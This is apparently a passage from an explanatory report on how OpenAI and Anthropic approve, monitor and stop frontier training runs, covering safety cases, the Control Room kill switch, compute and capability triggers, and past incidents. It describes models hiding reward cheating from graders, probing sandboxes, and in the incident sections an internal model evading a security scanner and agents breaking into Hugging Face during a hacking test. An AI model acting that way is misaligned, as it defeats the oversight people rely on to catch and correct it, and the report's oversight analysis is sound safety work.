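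OpenAI also wants developers to keep a model's written reasoning hidden from the automated graders. Suppose a model writes that it will cheat on a programming task, and the grader lowers its score for writing this. The model might learn to stop cheating, but it might equally learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI's monitors would then lose one of their best ways to detect the cheating.

Containment means limiting what the model can reach. OpenAI recommends attacking its own sandboxes and research systems with saved copies of models still in training. It also wants developers to keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. In November 2026, OpenAI added that developers should, for now, train frontier models without live internet access. It has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems or contact agents they should be isolated from.

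OpenAI wants its monitors to have high recall, meaning that they catch nearly all bad behaviour of the kinds they look for, though this generally produces more false alarms. An urgent alert would go to a person on call, and the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged the alert in time, for example because that person was asleep. By contrast, under the stricter monitoring that OpenAI described in August, according to Help Net Security, staff were expected to pause the activity themselves if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

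These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company or the initial training in which a model learns from a vast stock of text and other data. Starting with reinforcement learning makes some sense, because that is when a model practises using tools and might attack a real system. But a model acquires much of its knowledge in initial training, including knowledge it could later use to do harm, and the guidelines do not require a safety case for the decision to start it.

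### Who accepts the safety case

At OpenAI, the team that wants to train a model also argues that training it is safe, so another employee writes a dissent report. That employee looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk independently, and the training team has to respond, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The head of safety therefore has much more power over training than the Safety Advisory Group has over deployment, where it can only make recommendations. It is unclear whether the chief executive can overrule a veto.

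It is also unclear what happens if one of the leaders doesn't respond. The run has to wait if each leader must approve the safety case, but it can go ahead if each only has the right to object. When there is pressure to start on time, this difference could decide whether a busy chief scientist reads the safety case.

The reviewers may also be judging their own earlier decision. According to Brockman, the chief scientist and the head of research divided compute among research projects. If they still do, they may already have decided that a run deserves tens of thousands of chips before they review its safety case. They know the work well, but to reject the run they would have to admit that their own choice was too dangerous. The head of safety is less likely to have that problem.

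OpenAI tries to change these incentives through performance reviews. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the senior leaders in charge of a run should be appraised partly on its safety case and on the response to any incident, and should answer for both. This could make leaders more careful before a run, but it could also tempt them to classify an incident as minor afterwards. It therefore works best when someone else decides how serious the incident was.

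In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but wanted the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that no single level of management would hold all the power. Adding reviewers could catch more flaws, especially if they work independently. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If they work independently, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one of them notices it. If they all read the same summary and rely on the same assumptions, they tend to miss the same flaws, and the chance may stay close to 50 per cent. A researcher who built the sandbox might know something that none of the executives do. But every extra veto gives someone another chance to block a safe run, perhaps for a bad reason.

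thezvi also doubted that the full list of measures would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries was the habit of enumerating risks. A team can answer every danger on its list and still miss one that nobody thought of.

### When an incident undermines the safety case

A safety case can become invalid while the model is still training. Suppose 12 runs use the same type of sandbox and an engineer discovers that a model could escape it. All 12 safety cases relied on that sandbox, so the company cannot repair one run and let the others continue. According to 卜, OpenAI therefore wants developers to have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run when they discover such a problem.

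After a serious incident, researchers should look for its cause in the model's training. They might repeat part of it without one of the environments and see whether the bad behaviour disappears. They could also put the model back in the same situation many times and measure how often it misbehaves. If it breaks a rule in 3 of 1,000 attempts, a handful of ordinary tests would probably have missed this.

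IT之家 reports that OpenAI also wants developers to be able to identify every use of a misaligned model and undo the effects where necessary. One model may write training data for a second or grade its answers, so stopping the first does not remove its influence on the second.

During the investigation, staff should receive regular updates and be able to request the original records of what the model did. The company should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends. thezvi would start this process earlier, as soon as a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That seems wise for serious attempts, since a model that fails to escape may succeed after more training.

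OpenAI says it has begun to put these recommendations into practice. In November, it listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. But it says that matching the rigour of an aviation or nuclear safety case is still a distant goal, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

### Control Room and the power to stop a run

OpenAI has since built a technical means of stopping research jobs, which it calls Control Room. The company announced it on 9 November 2026, and Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

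1. A researcher starts a job, such as a reinforcement learning experiment or an evaluation, and the job's software requests an identification number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If someone has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

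At OpenAI, a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitor watching OpenAI's frontier models during training is itself an AI model and can order a stop when it detects a problem. OpenAI says this monitor detected the September incident in which a model in training contacted an outside chatbot.

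Senior leaders must therefore review a frontier reinforcement learning run before it starts, but a single researcher or an AI monitor can interrupt one. This asymmetry is sensible. At the invented price of $2 per chip-hour, mistakenly stopping 50,000 chips for an hour costs at most $100,000, a small loss compared with letting a model attack another company. Letting one researcher interrupt a run also means that a junior researcher doesn't have to persuade an executive during an emergency.

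The stop order can take up to 35 seconds to work because the system briefly stores earlier permissions to cope with the large number of requests. OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay, but detection can take far longer. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, then gave its teams another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A run could therefore continue for an hour even if everyone met their targets. A monitor that orders the stop itself can avoid most of that hour's delay.

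If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines reject all requests until it works again, even if nobody has noticed a danger. The Insider reports that this already applied to frontier research in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models that run outside the system, because Control Room cannot stop them.

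Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. This rule goes further than the September guidelines because it covers evaluations and other research as well as training. It is less clear who approves the safety cases for smaller jobs. A chief scientist could hardly read thousands of them, so presumably one document covers many similar jobs, or less senior staff approve the routine ones. Control Room can enforce the rule that a job needs a safety case, but it cannot assess the quality of the argument.

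Initial training may also fall outside this control. Control Room works by refusing output from a model, and reinforcement learning cannot continue without that output. Initial training mostly uses data the company has already collected, so OpenAI would probably need a different way to stop it.

It is also unclear who may restart a job that Control Room has stopped. When OpenAI reviewed the research jobs it had paused after the Hugging Face break-in, some resumed under the new controls and others needed further changes first. The September guidelines call for documentation before a run continues, which suggests that leaders should review the safety case again after a serious stop, though a brief false alarm would hardly justify one.

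CIOL points out that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many of the stops were mistakes. Those figures would help show whether researchers feel free to stop a run. If researchers never used the system in a year of training, it could be because the models behaved well or because nobody wanted to be the one to interrupt an expensive run.

### The RSO and Anthropic's training runs

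Anthropic's RSO has broader power over development than any single reviewer in OpenAI's guidelines. Anthropic's policy doesn't limit that power to reinforcement learning, so it could cover the decision to start initial training. But the policy doesn't define "relevant", so outsiders cannot tell whether the RSO approves every large run or only the few that raise new concerns.

The Risk Reports do not settle this, because Anthropic does not tie them to the start of a training run. If it publishes a report on 1 January and trains a model from 1 February to 1 May, the next report may not appear until 1 July. The start of a run does not trigger one of Anthropic's separate public analyses either. The RSO may have examined the run carefully, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receives regular briefings that cover model training, but the public would not necessarily hear about either.

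Anthropic's policy also describes nothing comparable to Control Room. The RSO can withhold approval, but the policy does not specify who can interrupt a run overnight or how quickly.

Anthropic does commit to delaying development in one situation. If it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will delay development as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

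In December 2026, the Greek technology site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic had decided to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents. The report does not identify who made the decision.

### Rules based on compute and rules based on risk

Compute is clearly a factor in the financial decisions, but the safety rules depend mainly on what a model can do and what researchers let it do.

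| Decision or rule | Who decides | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Buying compute | Usually the board, for the largest contracts | Cost |
| Dividing compute at OpenAI, as of 2025 | Senior leaders, then the chief scientist and head of research | Priorities, with no known formula |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | OpenAI's leaders | An amount of compute: 20 per cent of what it had secured by July 2023 |
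| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Whether the job is a frontier reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI's monitoring alerts, as of August 2026 | Safety, security and research teams | The model's capability and its use of tools |
| Stopping a job through Control Room | A researcher or a monitoring system | A judgement that something is wrong |
| Anthropic's development decisions | The RSO, jointly with the chief executive for plans that depend on a Risk Report | An assessment of risk |

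A company can base its rules on a model's capability instead of a run's compute, as OpenAI did with its alert rule. In August, the rule applied to reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, an existing OpenAI model. It therefore covered short experiments on powerful models as well as runs lasting months. A compute threshold for each run could easily miss a short experiment, even one that taught the model to break into computers.

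A compute limit is much harder to dispute, though, because two engineers can add up a run's chip-hours and get the same answer even if they honestly disagree about whether the run counts as "frontier" or a decision as "relevant". This matters because the people who want to start a run may also be the first to classify it. OpenAI's rules use amounts of compute mainly in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which takes its scope from Californian and European legal definitions that refer to training compute.

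## What sends a decision to a higher level?

A trigger is the condition that sends a decision to a higher level of authority. In purchasing, the trigger is usually a price. For frontier models, legislators and developers use four others: how much compute went into training, what the model can do, how fast AI research is moving, and how much has changed since the last review.

Some triggers only start a new assessment, which may or may not reach an executive. In 2024, for example, Anthropic changed its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help) into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. A company can set this kind of trigger low because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing.

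### Compute

A compute trigger is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵. Neither law uses its threshold to determine who inside a company must approve a training run, but a company could use the same numbers for its own approval tiers.

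The developer counts the operations in a training run, and can do most of the calculation before the run starts. None of the other triggers gives such early and precise warning. Suppose a run uses 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed. It performs about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so it passes the EU's threshold on the sixth day and California's on the 58th.

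However, compute is only a rough guide to danger. A compute threshold can catch a badly designed run that produces a mediocre model and miss an efficient run that produces a dangerous one. Such misses become more common as methods improve. Anthropic's policy gives the example of algorithms becoming three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations two years from now would achieve as much as 9 × 10²⁶ do today, so much more capable models would fall below a fixed threshold.

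### Measured capability

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, notes that every developer policy in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses three tiers instead. For biological and chemical weapons, a model in Tier 1 adds little to what a search engine offers, or gives experts minor help. In Tier 2, it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training to create a known threat. In Tier 3, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

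The developer's own staff usually do the measuring, sometimes with outside evaluators. OpenAI starts with tests that approximate the real danger and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier. It may then ask experts to probe the model further, and it judges the evidence as a whole. Two people could therefore look at the same scores and disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

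Developers can't test a model before training begins. They can test saved copies during training, but the model may keep improving after the last test. Test results also tend to understate what a model can do, because users may later find better prompts or tools. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

Loss of control is particularly hard to test for. A model in OpenAI's Tier 2 for this risk can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, so it might pass the tests meant to identify it. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and it has not settled on tiers for harmful manipulation.

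### Pace of research

Anthropic's policy has a trigger for the speed of AI research, because models that accelerate research could make every other danger arrive sooner. The trigger is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to.

Doubled progress means that one year brings as much improvement as two normal years. Suppose that in a normal year actual compute triples and efficiency triples, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. A year of doubled progress is then equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one (9 × 2). Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve this, since twice the effort may not yield twice the progress.

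Anthropic compares the new pace of progress with two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Progress must be twice as fast as both. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for much of the increase.

In July 2026, Anthropic revised the test to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in ordinary progress. If researchers run out of easy ideas and ordinary progress halves, but AI tools double the progress that remains, the overall pace is unchanged. Anthropic decided that this should not count because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. The trigger is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate. Anthropic acknowledges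 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The company judges the pace of its own research. It can act on an expected doubling without waiting a full year, but it still needs several models to establish a convincing trend. The cause of a speedup is even harder to determine. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that progress in OpenAI's initial training accelerated steeply in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. Honest analysts could easily disagree about whether automation's part was substantial.

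A waiting period avoids much of this difficulty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation with speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build a more capable successor, according to *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta). *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. Checking whether a company waited mostly requires two dates, although someone still has to decide which models the rule covers.

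### Change since the last review

The fourth kind of trigger compares a model with one the company has already reviewed. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic carried out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. The time limit had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

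Under its governance framework, OpenAI updates the safety report for a model covered by the EU's law if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. This could happen because further training has materially changed what the model can do, OpenAI has connected it to more of its systems, or a serious incident has occurred. For its most capable models, the company also decides every six months whether an update is necessary. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, but if that release slips, the old report may stay in place for longer than intended.

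A developer usually knows that it has changed something, but not how much the change matters until it tests the model. Small changes can also add up. Suppose a developer reviews any update that improves a model's score on a dangerous task by at least 10 per cent. If it compared each version only with the one before, five updates of 8 per cent each would improve the score by 47 per cent without a review. It should instead compare each version with the last one it reviewed.

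| Trigger | Who measures it | When it can be known | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The developer's engineers | Mostly before the run | Misses efficient models and flags large, harmless ones |
| Capability | The developer's testers, sometimes with outsiders | Once there is a model to test | Misses abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Pace of research | The developer | Usually after several models | Recognises an acceleration late or attributes it to the wrong cause |
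| Change since the last review | The team making the change, or a reviewer | The change at once, its effect after testing | Misses small changes that add up |

Anthropic's rule that sends some Risk Reports to the board and trustees fits none of these kinds, because it depends on the company's argument for going ahead rather than on a measurement.

### A small amount of training with a large effect

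Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's initial training and another 4 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning adds only 5 per cent to the compute, but the model learns from it to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help.

The total of 8.4 × 10²⁵ is still below California's threshold. The model passed the EU's threshold during initial training, so the later training triggers nothing new. Anthropic's old fourfold rule would catch the change only if the company's estimate of effective compute reflected the new skill, and its six-month rule might catch it months later. A capability trigger works much better here if someone repeats the cybersecurity tests after the second stage and gives the model the tools it needs to use its full abilities.

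OpenAI's models may have followed a similar pattern. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models perform after initial training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that these figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason step by step. A compute trigger might still have caught the gains, since the figures do not include how much compute the later training used. The researcher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the published curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

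A company can still use a training run's planned compute to decide early who should prepare the tests, then let the results determine who must approve the next step. Any substantial later training should lead to new tests, even if it uses little compute.

### When nobody can rule out a threshold

A test can leave doubt about whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence that it had, because the company could not rule it out. Its governance framework gives this as an example of the safety margins OpenAI applies, but does not commit the company to doing the same every time.

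Anthropic adopted a similar burden of proof in 2024, when it gave up its fixed tests, partly because they could miss new risks. It began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also dropped its rule of testing with a sixfold buffer before the threshold, explaining that the science of testing was not yet good enough to confidently predict how large the buffer should be.

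The main cost of this caution is false alarms. Suppose a company assesses 100 models, of which 10 are really over a threshold:

| Rule | Dangerous models sent up (of 10) | Harmless models sent up (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Send up only on positive evidence | 6 | 2 |
| Send up unless ruled out | 9 | 30 |

The cautious rule catches three more dangerous models and produces 28 more false alarms, so it is worth using if missing a dangerous model is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm. That seems clearly true, because a false alarm causes a delay of a few days, while a missed model could cause a catastrophe.

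But a false alarm can do more harm than a few days' delay. The company may restrict a harmless model, which would stop people who defend computer systems from using it to look for flaws. Senior reviewers may also become less careful if 30 of the 39 models they see turn out to be harmless. And as all the leading models approach a threshold, the company may be unable to rule out that any of them has crossed it. Every model then goes to the senior reviewers, and the trigger no longer helps them decide which ones need most of their attention.

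Requiring a company to rule out danger also gives its teams a reason to test well. If only positive evidence of danger sends a decision to a higher level, a team can avoid that review by testing badly, since poor tests are unlikely to find anything. If the company has to rule the danger out, poor tests leave the question open and the decision goes to a higher level anyway.

### Contracts just under the limit

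People who want to avoid a review may also change what they propose, for instance by asking for $49,900 when a manager can approve up to $50,000. Economists call the resulting cluster of contracts just below the limit bunching, and they look for it by plotting the number of contracts at each value. Without manipulation, the number should change smoothly. If there are about 100 contracts in each nearby price band, but 160 just below the limit and 40 just above it, buyers have probably moved about 60 contracts from above the limit to below it.

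*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), by Ján Palguta and Filip Pertold, studies a Czech public procurement reform that let officials choose which firms to invite, instead of holding an open competition, when a contract's estimated value was below new thresholds. Officials estimated the value beforehand, so they could influence which rules applied. Palguta and Pertold compared the estimates before and after the reform and found that contracts began to bunch just below the thresholds. This comparison is stronger evidence than the post-reform distribution alone, because any harmless reasons for contracts to cluster around a round number would probably have existed before the reform too. Manipulated contracts were also more likely to go to firms with anonymous owners.

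Ferenc Szucs found a similar pattern in Hungary in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024). After a reform removed the obligation to hold open auctions for contracts below a certain estimated value, public agencies set many estimates just low enough to avoid an auction. Agencies that did this deliberately may differ from the others, which makes it difficult to measure the reform's effects by comparing contracts on either side of the threshold. Szucs therefore used a model of how agencies choose contract values, and found that the extra discretion led to higher prices and less productive contractors.

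Bunching just below the approval limit does not prove corruption. An official may trim a purchase to save weeks of paperwork, and sometimes the smaller purchase is all the office needs. But some decisions that the limit was meant to send to a higher level still don't get there.

No published study appears to have tested whether AI developers keep training runs or models just below a trigger. Outsiders would struggle to test this, because companies train few frontier models and often keep secret how much compute they used. A developer could look for bunching among its own smaller jobs, of which there may be thousands. If the number of jobs just below a limit on chip-hours suddenly rose when the limit was introduced, the developer would have much the same evidence as Palguta and Pertold.

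Researchers have a motive to stay below the limit, because they can then start today instead of waiting for an executive. They can easily do this by stopping a run slightly early or dividing it in two. Capability scores are harder to adjust precisely, but a team can choose an easier test or put less effort into drawing out the model's abilities. The procurement studies are therefore a good reason to expect some avoidance at AI companies, but not a basis for predicting how much.

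### Making a trigger harder to avoid

One remedy is to add up related decisions. European procurement law generally forbids buyers to split a purchase to escape its rules. California's AI law likewise counts the compute for later reinforcement learning and other material changes together with the original training. An AI company could apply the same principle to its approval tiers. If the limit is 10²⁵ operations, four consecutive runs of 3 × 10²⁴ on the same model should count as 1.2 × 10²⁵ and require higher-level approval.

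The company needs a clear definition of "related", or teams will argue that each run has a different purpose. The history of a model's weights is a good starting point. If a run begins with the weights that an earlier run produced, the company can count the two runs as related. This would not catch every connection, because a team can also use one model to write training data for another.

If auditors randomly check some jobs that did not need senior approval, a team cannot be sure that keeping a run small will prevent it from being examined. Auditors could check jobs just below the limit more often, since runs would cluster there if teams were sizing them to avoid senior approval. How often auditors need to check depends on how common violations are and how many the company is willing to miss.

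The company can also take the measurement away from the people who want approval. Czech officials could manipulate the estimates because they made them. The software that assigns chips to jobs could record chip-hours automatically. Capability tests need more judgement, so a separate team should choose and run them. Like internal auditors, that team should not report to the executive who wants to launch the model.

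Outside testers have incentives too. For external reviews of its Risk Reports, Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company and avoids those that depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. The same standard would make sense for anyone who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, though Anthropic's policy does not apply it to them.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

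A company that sets its own triggers can also raise them when a competitor gets ahead. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed threshold. The limits could change as safety methods improved and people's abilities developed. With common standards, a careful company would not lose ground by taking more precautions than its competitors.

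OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist had proposed using this measure to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If it gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/4 in another, its perplexity over the two is √(2 × 4), or about 2.8. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

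OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is still better. Free Press Journal gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

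Perplexity is a serious candidate for a trigger because it might signal that a model is entering unknown territory, while a capability test can only find an ability that somebody thought to test for. Developers can also track perplexity during training, and it improves when better methods produce a better model with the same number of operations, which a compute count would miss. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called it a natural metric for setting limits on the pace of development.

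But perplexity would probably miss the invented model that learned to exploit software flaws during reinforcement learning. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's own list of the measure's weaknesses, including that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. If a shared limit relied mainly on perplexity, a developer could stop initial training at 0.71, just short of a limit at 0.70, and put its remaining compute into reinforcement learning. That would be a form of bunching, and the resulting model could be more dangerous than one trained slightly past the limit. The proposal would therefore have to rely heavily on its "other tests".

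Comparing companies would also be hard. They use different training data and test texts, and they divide text into tokens differently, so 0.70 at one company may not mean the same thing at another. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, and InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify them. An independent body could address both problems by testing every developer's models on the same secret texts and scoring them per character instead of per token, but it would need access to the models before release.

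Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had a way to monitor what the models do. Free Press Journal gives the example of a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI has not proposed a number for the limit or settled who would enforce it and what role governments would play. A developer could therefore still decide for itself whether its monitoring was good enough to continue.

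## Did the approval rules hold when they were tested?

The known cases run from late 2022 to late 2026. They include a model test that went ahead without the required approval, a launch with very little time for safety checks, and several costly decisions to stop. Developers stopped some releases before anyone was harmed, but they mostly stopped research after their models had broken into something. Companies rarely disclose whether staff, executives or directors made these decisions.

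### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review OpenAI's most powerful models before release. Late in 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Nobody has publicly named the person at Microsoft who decided to go ahead.

According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by chance, when an employee asked one of them about it after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The public found out in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to Kevin Roose of the New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had run small tests without prior review. It added that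 the joint board had approved them later. That approval came too late to protect the people who had already used the model.

The same winter, OpenAI's directors were considering three additions to GPT-4. Altman told them the joint board had approved all three, according to Hagey. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found an approval for only one.

This account comes largely from people who dismissed Altman in November 2023, days before he returned. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety. That conclusion does not show what the joint board had approved, and the joint board's records do not appear to be public.

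OpenAI's new directors set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, but the company's published rules still do not appear to require executives to show the board evidence for the approvals they report. The discrepancy in 2022 emerged only because one director asked.

### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to test its frontier models for catastrophic risks. The framework was five months old when OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The company's leaders set the launch date, and the testers had about a week to test the model.

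Anonymous employees described that week to the Washington Post in July. They felt the company had pressed them to hurry, and one complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them and the company was rethinking its approach.

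The tests did take place, so OpenAI probably complied with the wording of its rule, but the schedule weakened the review. A tester who found a serious problem on the fifth day would have had two days to convince executives to cancel a public launch. The promised rethink does not seem to have led to more testing time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine some of OpenAI's new models, compared with months for GPT-4.

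### Anthropic's list of its own shortfalls

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and published four shortfalls:

- It had to test its models every three months, and finished one round three days late.
- It replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.
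- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic did not identify who had made these choices. It judged that all four posed minimal risk and argued that the three extra days had led to better tests. The third shortfall was probably the most serious, because weak tests can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Anthropic began to track weaknesses of the third kind. It dealt with the other three mainly by changing the policy. It doubled the interval to six months, clarified the wording about placeholder tests and dropped the required margin. Changing a badly written rule is reasonable, but a company that writes its own rules can return to compliance this way after almost any breach. The reasons for each change therefore deserve as much attention as the breach itself.

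The list is unusual because Anthropic published it voluntarily. A yearly self-review can miss things that employees notice, and in February 2026 Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting possible violations. Staff can now ask informally whether something might be a violation before deciding whether to report it.

### Releases that OpenAI delayed

In July 2025, OpenAI was about a week away from publishing the weights of its first open model in years. The company's rules leave release decisions to its chief executive, Sam Altman, who announced an indefinite delay. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Greek news site Liberal.gr, he wrote on X that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas again, because it could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI then trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity,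 concluded that even this version did not reach the company's High level, and released the open model in August.

Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. OpenAI had already postponed the model by a month after what Altman called an unexpected and quite amazing research result. On the day of the second delay, a research vice-president wrote that the company wanted a model it could be proud of in every respect. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open model the same day. Still, OpenAI spent at least part of the extra time on the tests it had promised.

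Directors have delayed releases too. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more information had held up models many other times, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, welcomes the testimony but points out that the dates and reasons remain unknown. These are the clearest known cases of board members stopping anything at a frontier developer.

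### An internal model that evaded a scanner

In 2026, OpenAI withdrew an internal model built to work on tasks for long periods. No published rule appears to specify who may suspend a model that only staff use, and it is unclear who suspended this one.

The model had taken steps to get past a security scanner and had openly stated this purpose in comments to the user and in its written reasoning, according to IT Brief UK, which relied on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI restored the model after changing how it monitors sessions. The old safeguards judged each action separately, so a model could reach a forbidden result through a series of permitted steps. The new ones follow the whole session and can pause it if the model seems to be trying to get around an instruction or a safety boundary. OpenAI also built new tests from incidents like this one and changed the model's training, because it had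 found that models remember instructions less reliably during very long tasks.

OpenAI stopped this model after a fairly contained failure and repaired the safeguard before putting the model back into use, although a model that concealed its intentions would have been harder to catch.

### Who authorised the Hugging Face test?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with a set of problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI's published rules did not make clear who had to approve such a test. Neither the OpenAI governance framework nor Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework appears to name anyone who must approve tests of an unreleased model with its usual safeguards switched off.

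The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as routine and does not appear to name an approver either. OpenAI had removed the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests to its public models. It had a good reason, since the test could not measure how well a model attacks computers if the classifiers blocked the attacks.

That reason does not apply to monitoring, because a system that reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff need not affect the test. But OpenAI's monitors did not run on these tests, as the company acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had concentrated them on frontier training runs and internal deployment, which it considered the most dangerous activities. An approver who asked for a list of the missing safeguards and a reason for each might have noticed the lack of monitoring.

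OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company had already used what it learned from the incident to improve them.

Staff had several opportunities to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
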